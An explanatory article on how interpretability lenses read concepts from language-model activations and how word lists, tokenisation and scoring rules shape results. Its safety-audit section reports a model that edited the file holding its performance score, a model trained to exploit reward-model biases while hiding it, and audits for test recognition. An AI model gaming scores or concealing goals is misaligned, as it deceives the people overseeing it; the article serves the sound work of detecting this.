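# How Concept Word Lists and Tokenisation Affect Interpretability Results

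## How concepts are read from a language model's activations

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, the intermediate steps are long lists of numbers called activations, which people can't read directly. One family of methods, called lenses, converts them into words. A lens ranks the model's whole vocabulary by how strongly the activations at one point in the computation favour each item. Researchers then look near the top of the ranking for words that name a concept, and when they find some, they often report that the model was "thinking of" it. Much of that conclusion depends on the researchers' own choices, such as which words to look for.

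Suppose a model is given the invented prompt "The director of the film in which a clownfish searches for his son is". The answer is Andrew Stanton. The model could identify the film as *Finding Nemo* and then recall who directed it. The title would then be an intermediate concept, something the model must work out on the way to an answer and which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model could also have learned a direct association between clownfish and Stanton from its training text and skipped the film. Its answer would be the same either way, which is why people want to look at the activations.

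Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used prompts of this kind to study Claude, the model family made by their employer, Anthropic. In one prompt, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the intermediate concept is "spider" and the answer is 8.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are items from the model's fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It often includes the space before a word, so "film" with a leading space and "film" without one can be two separate tokens. The tokeniser tends to split longer or rarer words into several tokens. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the tokens for "crookedly" include "ook" and "edly".

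For each token position in the prompt, a transformer (the standard design for language models) keeps a vector called the residual stream, usually several thousand numbers long. At the start, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. The model then runs a fixed sequence of processing steps called layers, each of which uses the vector and adds to it. In each layer, the attention block carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and the MLP block processes the information already at each position. After enough layers, the vector at "is", the last word of the film prompt, can hold information from earlier positions about the clownfish, the son and the request for a director.

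At the end, the model turns a vector back into a token. It rescales the final vector (normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, usually written W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In the film prompt, a model that has learned the answer would give a high probability to the first token of "Andrew".

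### The logit lens

The simplest lens applies this last step too early on purpose. It takes the residual-stream vector h from some earlier layer and treats it as though it were the final one:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The output is the set of probabilities the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. Repeating this at every layer shows roughly how the prediction develops.

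*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the logit lens gives filler such as "been", "not" and "a". The tokens "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

The earlier layers may have represented the concept even though "spider" appears only in later layers' logit lens output. The model normally applies the unembedding only to final-layer vectors, and a middle layer may store the same information along different directions. In that case, the logit lens decodes a meaningful vector into nonsense.

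### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to correct for this. They start by considering a small change to the vector h at one layer and one token position. The change travels through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vectors at that position and every later one. If the change is small enough, the shift is proportional to it. The Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that gives how much each number in the final vector moves relative to a small change in each number of h.

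A Jacobian computed from a single prompt mixes two things, the model's general tendency to turn an activation into a certain word and whatever use the model happens to be making of that activation in that prompt. To isolate the first, Gurnee and colleagues average. They take the effect of each position on itself and on all later positions, average over all these pairs within a prompt, and then average over a thousand prompts drawn from text that resembles the model's training data. This leaves one square matrix J for each layer, and the lens inserts it before the usual final step:

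Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

If J is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

Applying the matrix J can change which token a lens ranks first for the same activation. Suppose a toy model's residual stream has only two numbers and its vocabulary has only two tokens, "fish" and "Nemo". The unembedding scores "fish" by the first number and "Nemo" by the second. Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens reads a middle-layer vector of (3, 1) as 88% "fish" and 12% "Nemo". Now suppose that the later layers, on average, swap the two numbers. J makes the same swap, which turns the vector into (1, 3), so the Jacobian lens reads the same activation as 88% "Nemo".

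A high score means that, across ordinary contexts, an activation like this one tends to make the word more likely now or at some later point. It does not mean that the model is about to output the word. The lens also does not predict exactly what the remaining layers will do on a given prompt, because those layers are not linear and J describes their average effect. The lens has exactly one direction per token (the corresponding row of W_U J), so a name without its own token, as may be the case for *Finding Nemo*, can show up only in pieces.

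On the Gemma prompt, the animal appears at an earlier layer with the Jacobian lens than with the logit lens. *J-Space* reports that "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first at layers 22 to 24, before body parts such as "legs" and "claws" replace it at layer 25. This is only one prompt on one small model, but Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediates. They measured how often the intermediate reached the top few tokens, and the Jacobian lens scored higher on all six sets. Its lead was modest on the two-step factual prompts, which are the most similar to the film prompt, and they say they still find the logit lens very useful in practice. The gap is widest in the earlier layers. They illustrate the difference with a prompt whose intermediate is "Mars" and whose answer is "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", while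 the logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" but gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in earlier layers.

A third method, the tuned lens, also fits a map for each layer but trains it to match the model's final prediction. On the Mars prompt, it ranked "red" first from about two fifths of the way through the model, ahead of the intermediate concept.

### The analyst's three choices

Any lens produces far too much output for an analyst to read in full. The film prompt has 14 words. If each word were one token and the analyst looked at 25 layers (the number Gurnee and colleagues sample), the lens would produce 350 ranked lists, each covering the entire vocabulary. To get a yes or no answer about *Finding Nemo* from these lists, the analyst has to make three choices.

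First, the analyst decides which words count as the concept and puts them in a concept list. For the film *Finding Nemo*, the title belongs on the list, but "Nemo" alone might also count, as might "Pixar", the studio that made the film, or "Marlin", Nemo's father. Each added word makes a hit easier to get but weaker evidence for the concept, because a word like "Pixar" also fits many other films.

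The analyst then has to match those words to tokens, because the lens ranks only tokens. "Nemo" might have one token with a leading space and another without, or it might have no token of its own and begin with a fragment that dozens of other names share. Capitals and plurals also matter. The top-ranked entry in the Gemma example was "Spiders", which a program searching for the exact string "spider" would have missed.

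The last choice is which token of the prompt to read, known as the readout position, and at which layers. Position matters because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. At the word "film" the model has not yet processed "clownfish", so no lens could find *Finding Nemo* there except by luck. Layers matter because readouts at the same position can differ greatly with depth. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, and applied the Jacobian lens at the "ook" in "crookedly". The readout began with "arithmetic" and "math", moved to "nine" and then to "seven", and in the final layers switched to "edly", the next piece of the word being copied. An analyst who checked only those final layers would have missed the arithmetic. Readouts from roughly the first third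 of the model are mostly noise.

Analysts choose which words, positions and layers to check, so two careful analysts can disagree about a single run of the model. Suppose the lens ranks "Pixar" second and "Nemo" eighth at the word "son" in a middle layer, while at the final "is" the late layers show only "Andrew" and other first names. One analyst lists "Nemo" and "Pixar", searches the top ten tokens at every position and every middle layer, and reports that the model identified the film. The other accepts only the title, represented by the token "Finding", checks only the late layers at "is", and reports no trace of the film. Both read the rankings correctly, but the first analyst's broad search allowed many more chances of an accidental hit, and the second looked where the answer had probably already displaced the intermediate concept.

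### Readouts in safety audits

A wrong verdict on the film prompt does little harm, because everyone knows which film it is. But researchers have begun to use the same readouts to audit models for things they do not say. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, describes using the Jacobian lens to look for signs that Claude has recognised a test, is fabricating data or is pursuing a hidden goal.

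In one case from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values and "realistic" in the sentence where it decided to make the edit. Anthropic reads "realistic" as a likely sign that the model intended to make the numbers look plausible. That interpretation is reasonable, but it is persuasive because of the visible edit to the file, since the word alone would fit many innocent thoughts about data.

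Another test used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Reward models score a language model's answers during training. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the tokens "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 at the start of the model's responses. Both appeared even when the model was answering unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and neither appeared in a comparison model without the hidden goal. The logit lens did not show either word in the trained model at the same positions, so an auditor who relied on it to look for these words would have found no sign of the hidden goal.

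The researchers in that test knew the hidden goal, so they knew which two words to look for. An auditor examining an ordinary model doesn't know which words to include. If the list leaves out the right word, or the concept has no token of its own, the readout will look the same as it would for a model with no hidden goal.

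## How a word list is scored, and how often it succeeds by chance

After choosing words, positions and layers, an analyst needs a rule for turning the words' rankings into a score. The same readout can count as a success under one rule and a failure under another. The rule and the number of words, positions and layers searched also determine how often a list would succeed on activations unrelated to the concept.

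### Scoring rules

Suppose that, in the earlier film prompt, the lens ranks "Pixar" second and "Nemo" eighth at the word "son" in some middle layer, with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.01.

The simplest score is the best rank, meaning the highest place any listed word reaches. A list containing both words scores 2, and a list containing only "Nemo" scores 8.

Reciprocal rank is one divided by the rank, so the two lists score 0.5 and 0.125. This puts nearly all the weight on the first few places. Falling from first to second lowers the score by 0.5, about as much as falling from second to the bottom of the vocabulary. An average of reciprocal ranks over many prompts therefore mostly measures how often the concept came first or second.

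Probability mass is the sum of the lens's probabilities for all the listed words, here 0.21 or 0.01. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which studies models that recognise a test without saying so, similarly sums the probability on groups of tokens related to evaluation or deployment. One version of the score also subtracts the probability on a control group.

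A word can rank high and still have a low probability. *The Jacobian lens*, an unreviewed online tutorial, shows a readout from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, given the French for "The season after summer is". At the last layer, "automne" (autumn) ranks fourth in the vocabulary but has a probability of only 2.3%, because "année" (year) has a probability of 67%.

The measure that Gurnee and colleagues used is pass@k, the share of known intermediates that reach the top k. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, write it out for a prompt with a set I of intermediates:

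pass@k = (1/|I|) Σ 1[r(i) ≤ k], summed over each i in I

Here r(i) is the best rank that intermediate i reaches at any layer, and 1[...] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The scores are then averaged over prompts, so a prompt with several intermediates counts no more than a prompt with one.

The choice of k is arbitrary but can change the result, as with "Nemo", which fails at k = 5 and passes at k = 10. To avoid picking one value, researchers plot pass@k against log k over a range of k and take the area under the curve. Wang and Reid use k from 1 to 100 and divide the area by log₁₀ 100, which is 2, so that a perfect lens scores 1.

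For a single intermediate with best rank r, pass@k is 0 until k reaches r and 1 from then on. The normalised area is therefore

score = (2 − log₁₀ r) / 2

for ranks up to 100, and 0 for anything worse. First place scores 1, second scores 0.85 and tenth scores 0.5. (Wang and Reid approximate the area with trapezoids, which gives slightly higher values.) On this scale, moving from 100th to tenth is worth as much as moving from tenth to first. An average of 0.5 can mean that every intermediate ranked tenth. It can also mean that half of them ranked first and the other half never reached the top 100.

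### Taking the best result

When an analyst keeps only the best rank, adding a word, layer or position to the search can improve the score but never worsen it. Two scores are therefore comparable only if they come from equally broad searches.

In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of reading more layers. They applied the Jacobian lens to the last token of 92 two-step factual prompts in the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The intermediate answer was in the lens's top ten at layer 42 on 21% of prompts. Pooling the top tens of eight layers, from 36 to 50, raised this to 41%.

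Some of that increase could have come from accidental hits. To check, they asked another language model whether a summary of the readout named the target, repeated the question with a different prompt's target, and subtracted the second rate from the first. The corrected rate still rose from 24% to 46%, so the extra layers probably contained the intermediates. On 102 short passages that each evoke an unnamed concept, the raw rate rose from 11% to 16%, but the corrected rate rose only from 21% to 22%.

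In another experiment, Wang and Reid gave lists of 80 words to Mamba, a family of language models that carry a running memory from token to token. They counted how many earlier words appeared in the lens's top five at any layer they checked. For Mamba-1, the count was 0.3 words when they checked a sparse subset of layers and 7.5 when they checked all 63. An apparent trend from one generation of Mamba to the next disappeared once they checked the same number of layers in each.

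One remedy is to choose the layers before looking at the results. *U-Space* (2026), which studies uncertainty in language models, fixes the readout at two thirds of each model's depth. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses only layers between 38% and 92% of the depth, the range where Gurnee and colleagues found coherent readouts in Claude.

Another remedy is to average the score over layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, which proposes a modified Jacobian lens, reports pass@10 this way. A word that reaches the top ten at one of 60 layers scores 1/60, and a word that stays there for 30 layers scores 0.5. A single chance hit therefore adds little to the score, but averaging also penalises concepts that the model uses at only a few layers. In the Gemma example, "Spiders" ranked first at only three of 34 layers.

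### The chance rate under a uniform baseline

Suppose a readout has nothing to do with the prompt and simply puts the vocabulary in random order. Any given token then lands in the top k with probability k/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. An analyst who checks W words at L layers and P positions has W × L × P chances of a hit, so

expected hits = (W × L × P × k) / V

With k = 10, 60 layers and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, one word at one position gives 60 × 10 / 150,000 = 0.004 expected accidental hits per prompt, or an average of one in every 250 prompts. Six words at 20 positions give 7,200 opportunities for a hit and 0.48 expected hits. If those opportunities are independent, the probability that all of them miss is (1 − 10/150,000)^7,200, or about 0.62, which leaves a 38% chance of at least one hit.

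W in the formula counts tokens, so it grows if the analyst accepts several surface forms of each word. Six words can become 24 tokens if each is accepted with and without a leading space and with and without a capital. The expected number of chance hits is then 1.92, and the probability of at least one is 85%. Trying several concepts on the same prompt also makes a chance hit more likely. With ten separate lists of six tokens each, at least one concept would turn up by chance 99% of the time.

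The same calculation applies to the two analysts who disagreed about the film prompt. The first looked for two words in the top ten at all 14 positions and every middle layer. If there were 15 middle layers, the expected number of accidental hits was 0.028. The second looked for one word at one position in the late layers. If there were five late layers, the expected number was 0.0003, about 84 times smaller. Both figures assume that readouts are random orderings of the vocabulary. Real readouts are not, so the first analyst can't rely on the calculated 3% chance of a false alarm.

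### Layers that repeat each other

Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, neighbouring layers tend to produce similar rankings. This doesn't change the expected number of hits, but it clusters them. In the extreme case where all 60 layers gave identical rankings, six words at 20 positions would have only 120 independent chances, and the probability of any accidental hit would be 0.8% instead of 38%. Any hit that did occur would appear at all 60 layers.

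Real models fall somewhere in between, which by itself makes the 38% figure too high. An analyst who counts 12 hits when a word stays in the top ten for 12 consecutive layers overstates the evidence, because those layers are not independent tests. Closely related words, such as "spider" and "Spiders", are not independent either, since they tend to rise and fall together.

### Tokens that rank highly everywhere

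Unequal tokens can cause a much larger error in the other direction, because some tokens appear near the top of readouts on all kinds of prompts. Suppose a listed word reaches the top ten in 1% of unrelated readouts, which is 150 times the uniform rate. Checking that one word at 60 layers and 20 positions gives 12 expected hits by chance. A realistic calculation has to replace the uniform rate, k/V, with the measured rate for each word, which is one purpose of matched control lists.

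Part of the cause is geometric. As *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) sets out, a token's rank under the Jacobian lens depends on the inner product of the activation h with that token's lens vector d:

d · h = |d| |h| cos θ

The length of d varies between tokens, while h is the same for all of them. A token whose vector has length 2 and a cosine of 0.3 with the activation scores 0.6|h|. It outranks a token whose vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, which scores 0.5|h|, even though the second vector is closer in direction to the activation. A longer vector makes a token's score more extreme, whether positive or negative, so tokens with long vectors reach the top more easily whenever the angle is even roughly favourable.

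Activations also share a large component, whatever the text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues subtract the average activation when they compare directions in their own method, to reduce its influence. The lens formulas don't subtract it, so a token whose lens vector points along the average activation will get a higher score on every prompt.

In Mamba-2, a single coordinate of the residual stream is typically 128 times as large as the median one, and it gives many tokens' lens vectors a shared, nearly parallel component. When Wang and Reid deleted the corresponding row of the lens matrix, the normalised score rose from 0.029 to 0.045 on poetry but fell from 0.475 to 0.443 on two-step facts, so removing the shared component can also remove some real signal.

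Gurnee and colleagues had a similar problem with the template lens, their variant with one vector per listed word. A few words kept ranking near the top on transcripts where they had no obvious relevance. Gurnee and colleagues removed those words from the vocabulary, which worked, though they concede that the fix isn't principled.

Wang and Reid measured the chance floor directly by shuffling the coordinates of Mamba-2's memory before applying the lens, which keeps all the numbers but destroys their meaning. The normalised score on this scrambled input ranged from 0.021 on two-step facts to 0.164 on arithmetic. A uniform baseline with 63 layers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives roughly 0.03 for a word with one surface form and 0.10 for a word with four. The floor for arithmetic is higher than both, presumably because the intermediates are numbers, which are common tokens. On poetry,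 the unscrambled memory scored 0.101 and the scrambled version 0.049, so about half of the apparent success required no meaningful input.

### The six-set readout evaluation

The main evaluation of the Jacobian lens as a readout tool, in an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses a narrow search. Gurnee and colleagues knew each prompt's intermediates in advance, used only single-token ones, and applied each lens at one chosen position, counting a hit at any layer. With one word, one position and 60 layers, the uniform chance rate is 0.4% at k = 10 and 4% at k = 100.

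The six sets of prompts cover two-step facts, questions in other languages, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry, association and typos. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* gives examples of similar prompts. A Spanish prompt meaning "the opposite of 'big' is" should evoke the English word "small" before the model answers in Spanish. The misspelling "resturant" should evoke "restaurant". In the poetry example, the first line of a couplet about a wagging tail ends in "fog", and the lens should show "dog" at the line break. The association example describes a woman who can't buy groceries without strangers pointing and holding up their phones, and the unstated concept is "fame".

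On Claude, the Jacobian lens came first on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step facts and association and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. It is fitted to predict the next token, and in those two sets the readout position is a full stop or a line break, where the next token carries little information about the concept.

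Others have since run the same six sets on open models. Wang and Reid tested Pythia-2.8B, a transformer, and *The Jacobian lens* reports scores for Qwen3.5-0.8B without a tuned lens. Both report scores as normalised areas over log k.

| Prompt set | Pythia: Jacobian | Pythia: logit | Pythia: tuned | Qwen: Jacobian | Qwen: logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step facts | 0.470 | 0.296 | 0.353 | 0.530 | 0.262 |
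| Other languages | 0.324 | 0.214 | 0.217 | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Order of operations | 0.736 | 0.583 | 0.674 | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Typos | 0.377 | 0.287 | 0.239 | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Poetry | 0.063 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.031 |
| Association | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.053 | 0.003 |

The Jacobian lens scores highest in every row for both models, which is good evidence that its advantage is not limited to Claude. But the poetry and association scores are so low that its lead there means little. The tuned lens does better on Pythia than it did on Claude, beating the logit lens on five of the six sets. Wang and Reid found a counterexample in Nemotron-3.5, a hybrid of Mamba layers and attention, where the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on only one set.

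These scores don't depend on whether the model answers the question correctly, and pass@k doesn't penalise wrong words. A lens that ranked "Mars" third would get the same credit whether the first two words were "red" and "planet" or "Venus" and "Jupiter". But an analyst who didn't already know the answer would find those readouts very different.

### A small replication on GPT-2

In a small, unreviewed replication on GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens. The replication's author, a self-described beginner who used AI to write the code, measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next-token prediction on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, the Jacobian lens had a median rank of 220 and the logit lens 221.

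This is a different test from the six-set evaluation. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at matching Claude's next-token predictions through most of the network, and they consider that acceptable in a method meant to find intermediates. The replication's other main result is harder to explain away. The Jacobian lens was worse at predicting tokens one to five places further on, even though it is designed to capture effects on later outputs.

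The replication's more useful result concerns token frequency. Both lenses end with GPT-2's usual output step, which includes a bias that raises or lowers each token's score by a fixed amount whatever the activation. The author found a correlation of 0.656 between this bias and the logarithm of each token's frequency in a sample of 300,000 tokens. Common tokens therefore start with an advantage on every prompt.

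Subtracting the bias made both lenses perform much worse. At the earliest layer, the correct token's median rank went from 43 to 910 under the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 under the Jacobian lens. The logit lens still ranked the correct token higher at every layer, so the bias did not explain the gap between the two methods. But the logit lens's original rank of 43 was due in large part to a preference for common tokens regardless of the prompt.

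The author then kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the Jacobian matrix. This made the Jacobian lens score better at seven of the 11 layers, but the improvement was misleading. Only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts, and all were generic filler such as commas and spaces. Such tokens are often the correct next token, so a lens that always ranked them highly scored well. The remaining entries mostly reflected two dimensions in which GPT-2's activations are known to be unusually large.

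The author cautions that the result holds only for the models tested, which have 124 million and 355 million parameters. On the later tokens, the Jacobian lens trailed by about the same amount at every distance in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium it trailed by less, but the gap tended to grow with distance. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the larger versions of GPT-2 have not been tested. Earlier work also found that the logit lens performs unusually well on GPT-2. The author fitted the Jacobian lens on 30 and then 150 text sequences, whereas Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand. The smaller number is probably not the main problem, since on Claude ten sequences were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat both alternatives at finding intermediates.

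## Which words are allowed to stand for the concept

A listed word can also rank highly for reasons other than chance. The prompt may contain a related word, or the model may already be computing an answer that the word happens to fit. Correcting for the size of the search does not remove these hits, because something in the prompt causes them.

### Four lists for one film

An analyst could write at least four reasonable word lists for the concept *Finding Nemo*, given the prompt "The director of the film in which a clownfish searches for his son is".

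The strictest list has only the title words, "Finding" and "Nemo". "Finding" is a poor choice because the prompt contains "searches", and an activation that represents searching will probably favour "finding" whether or not it also represents a film. It is also an ordinary word that appears in news reports and scientific papers. "Nemo" is much more specific, although Jules Verne's submarine captain has the same name and a prompt about the sea could evoke him.

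Another list includes the character names "Marlin" and "Dory". Marlin is the clownfish in the prompt, so his name would be a good sign that the model has identified the film. But a marlin is also a large fish, and a dory is a fish or a small fishing boat. An analyst who ignores capitalisation to avoid missing surface forms can't distinguish the characters' names from these ordinary words.

A list of words associated with *Finding Nemo* might include "Pixar" and "fish". If the tokeniser splits "clownfish" into "clown" and "fish", then "fish" is already in the prompt. "Pixar" is not in the prompt, but it fits many other films and is also associated with the answer, Andrew Stanton, who is a Pixar director. A model that went straight from clownfish to Stanton might therefore show "Pixar" without ever representing the film.

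The last option is to accept all six words. The table gives an invented best rank for each word on each of four prompts: the film prompt, a similar prompt about *Toy Story* (another Pixar film), a question about where clownfish live, and a sentence about a detective who searches a city for his missing son.

| Word | Clownfish film | *Toy Story* | Clownfish habitat | Missing son |
|---|---|---|---|---|
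| Finding | 25 | 300 | 450 | 8 |
| Nemo | 12 | 350 | 60 | 900 |
| Marlin | 7 | 800 | 9 | 700 |
| Dory | 40 | 900 | 200 | 950 |
| Pixar | 3 | 2 | 400 | 900 |
| fish | 5 | 700 | 1 | 600 |

If a hit for *Finding Nemo* requires a word to reach the top ten, the title list gives a hit on the story about the missing son but not on the right prompt. The character names give hits on both the right prompt and the habitat question. The associated words give hits on every prompt except the story about the missing son. The combined list gives a hit on all four prompts, so its hits don't distinguish the right prompt from the others.

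Using only "Nemo", with a cut-off of 20, would give the right verdict on all four prompts. But such a rule is easy to find after looking at the table, and it might fail on a fifth prompt.

Several hits at once are also weaker evidence than they seem. Gurnee and colleagues had estimated that about 25 lens vectors are active in Claude at a time. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of invited reviews, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out that many of these could be redundant, or could describe different sides of one object or scene. Further analysis found only about six coherent ideas in total, typically one or two per layer. "Marlin", "Pixar" and "fish" in the same top ten may therefore be a single idea counted three times.

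### Echoes, ordinary meanings and answer leakage

Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to copy an unrelated sentence while thinking about a concept. Just mentioning the concept in the instructions could increase its prominence in the lens's output almost as much as telling the model to focus on it. A word related to the prompt may therefore rank highly only because the model has read the prompt.

Words from the prompt can still be informative if the prompt mentions the alternatives too. In another experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude had to decide whether to repeat its last choice or switch, depending on whether the outcome had made it "happy" or "sad". The prompt named both strategies, so an echo of the prompt would have made both appear strongly in the lens, but only the appropriate one did.

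The ordinary meanings of words may also cause trouble in safety audits. An automated auditing agent given the Jacobian lens did much worse on cases of reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) than on most others. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote one of the invited reviews, suggests that single tokens may represent reward hacking badly because "reward" is fairly ambiguous. He is not sure of this, and the agent's software or the labels could also explain the result.

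Answer leakage happens when a listed word's lens vector overlaps with the answer's. Suppose the vectors for "Pixar" and "Stanton" have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.4. If an activation points in the same direction as the "Stanton" vector, "Pixar" would score 40% as high as "Stanton", which could put it near the top of the ranking.

Gurnee and colleagues tested for leakage on two-step prompts like the one about the spider's legs. They swapped either the intermediate ("spider" for "ant") or the answer ("8" for "6") at different depths in the model. If the "spider" vector worked only because it contained some "8", both swaps should have started to work at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect about 17 percent earlier at the median. This is good evidence against leakage for the words they tested, but it does not rule out leakage for a word like "Pixar", which has its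 own relationship to the answer. On Qwen, Nanda found that swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate, perhaps because pairs such as France and Paris are linearly related.

The same problems arise with a real prompt from *jacobian-lens*, the code released with the Jacobian lens work: "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". The intermediate is Italy and the answer is the euro. "Italy" is a better target than any word on the film lists because it is not in the prompt and has few other meanings. "Europe" would be a bad addition because it is too close to "euro". A correct answer also doesn't confirm that the model identified Italy, since many countries use the euro and a model that had only worked out "somewhere in Europe" would still be right.

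### When the name never appears

Even a good list can miss information that the model is using. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When they asked it to predict that word, it answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens anywhere in the passage. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, words related to "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. Claude must have represented the grammar in some form both times, but the label appeared only when they asked for the part of speech.

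A broad list can work if the same list is used for both conditions being compared. In a related experiment, Gurnee and colleagues accepted any two-digit number in the top three, written as digits or as a word. When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, no numbers appeared, although it broke the line in roughly the right place. When they asked Claude for the length of a line, numbers appeared at 20 positions. The list was the same both times, so its breadth can't explain the difference.

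### The replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

Nanda's review includes a replication with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. They fitted the Jacobian lens on only 25 passages of 128 tokens each, mostly from a public text collection called the Pile. They skipped the first four tokens of each passage because the activations there are unusually large.

They then built their own versions of the six prompt sets, adapted to what Qwen could do. For comparison, they also looked for the Chinese word for each intermediate, for the answer, and for the English intermediate under the logit lens. They note that they did not refine the prompts much, which probably explains some of the differences from the original results.

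Their score was the harmonic mean of the intermediate's rank, which is one divided by the average reciprocal rank. A lower score is better. If the intermediate ranks first on one prompt and 100th on another, the average reciprocal rank is 0.505 and the harmonic mean is about 2, while the ordinary mean is 50.5.

The results for typos and other languages replicated, those for two-step facts were mixed, and those for poetry and arithmetic did not replicate. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia think experimenter error or a less capable model could explain the two failures. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a posted version of the review, Nanda still considers the core claims replicated, but he suspects that some of the original evidence may not generalise between models.

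Nanda, Blank and Bhatia count association as a success, although its scores looked poor. Each prompt allowed only one correct word, which they think made the task very difficult. When they read some of the outputs, relevant words seemed to rank much higher than others.

In the earlier prompt about the woman whom strangers photograph at the grocery shop, the expected word is "fame", but "celebrity", "famous" and "recognition" describe the situation just as well. Suppose that on ten such prompts the lens always ranks a good synonym first and the expected word 50th. The harmonic mean rank is 50 if only the expected word counts and 1 if the synonym also counts.

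### Loosening a list after seeing the results

Reading the outputs by hand is a weak test of whether the single-word rule caused the poor association scores, because people who know the target can connect many words to it. Suppose each of the top ten words in an unrelated readout has a 5% chance of seeming relevant to "fame". The chance that at least one seems relevant is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With a 10% chance per word, it is about 65%.

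Adding "celebrity" to the list after seeing it at the top of the readout guarantees a hit on that prompt. The score then partly measures how good the analyst is at finding connections. It would be safer to write down acceptable synonyms before running the lens, or to expand the list using half of the prompts and score it only on the other half. Someone who doesn't know which readout came from which prompt could also try to match the readouts to the prompts.

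A list fixed in advance has the opposite weakness, because it can contain only concepts someone thought of. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude fabricated search results, and the Jacobian lens showed words including "fake", "fraud" and "injection". Claude had apparently suspected a prompt injection, which is text planted to make a model follow someone else's instructions. Nanda writes that he would not have thought of this explanation on first reading. He considers the lens more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them, and wants more data on its false positives.

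These two uses need different lists. An analyst who is exploring can read the whole top ten and follow up anything odd. If "injection" looks important, the analyst can put it on a fixed list for a new set of prompts, some with planted instructions and some without.

### When the intermediate is a spread over many words

Anyone who lists only one correct word also assumes that the model represents only one intermediate answer. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, argue that models often keep several possible answers active at once. In their example, the model is asked for the first letter of a banana's colour. "Yellow", "brown" and "green" may all score highly in a middle layer, and "y", "b" and "g" then score highly in the last layer, in a similar order.

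They tested this on 6,547 prompts of 14 types, all about the country in which a celebrity was born. One type asks for that country's international calling code. The models were Llama-2 in two sizes, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. For every prompt, they applied the logit lens at each layer and recorded the scores of 117 countries, including the incorrect ones. If a country's name was split into several tokens, they generally used the first.

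They then tried to predict the final scores of all the possible answers from the country scores with a linear model:

a ≈ Q c

Here c is the list of 117 country scores at some layer, a is the list of answer scores at the last layer, and Q is a matrix fitted separately for each question type but kept the same for every celebrity. For calling codes, a has nine entries, one for each possible first digit. The researchers fitted Q on four fifths of the prompts and tested it on the rest, repeating this so that each fifth served once as the test set.

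From about two thirds of the way through the models, the country scores explained more than half of the variance in the answer scores on average (R² above 0.5). For calling codes in Llama-2-13B, R² was 0.86. The ranking of the top ten countries also matched that of their answers fairly closely. That would be surprising if the model had linked each celebrity directly to one answer and the countries were just a side effect.

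Shalev and colleagues also made up 100 names, which had no correct country. A linear model fitted on the real celebrities still explained more than 30% of the variance on average, and 61% for calling codes. They then asked about real celebrities' favourite fruits, which the models are unlikely to have learned, and got an R² of 0.45 for the fruit's colour. Country names therefore rise in the middle layers even when the model has no fact to recall. If "France" ranks highly after an invented name, the model may be inferring the country from how the name sounds.

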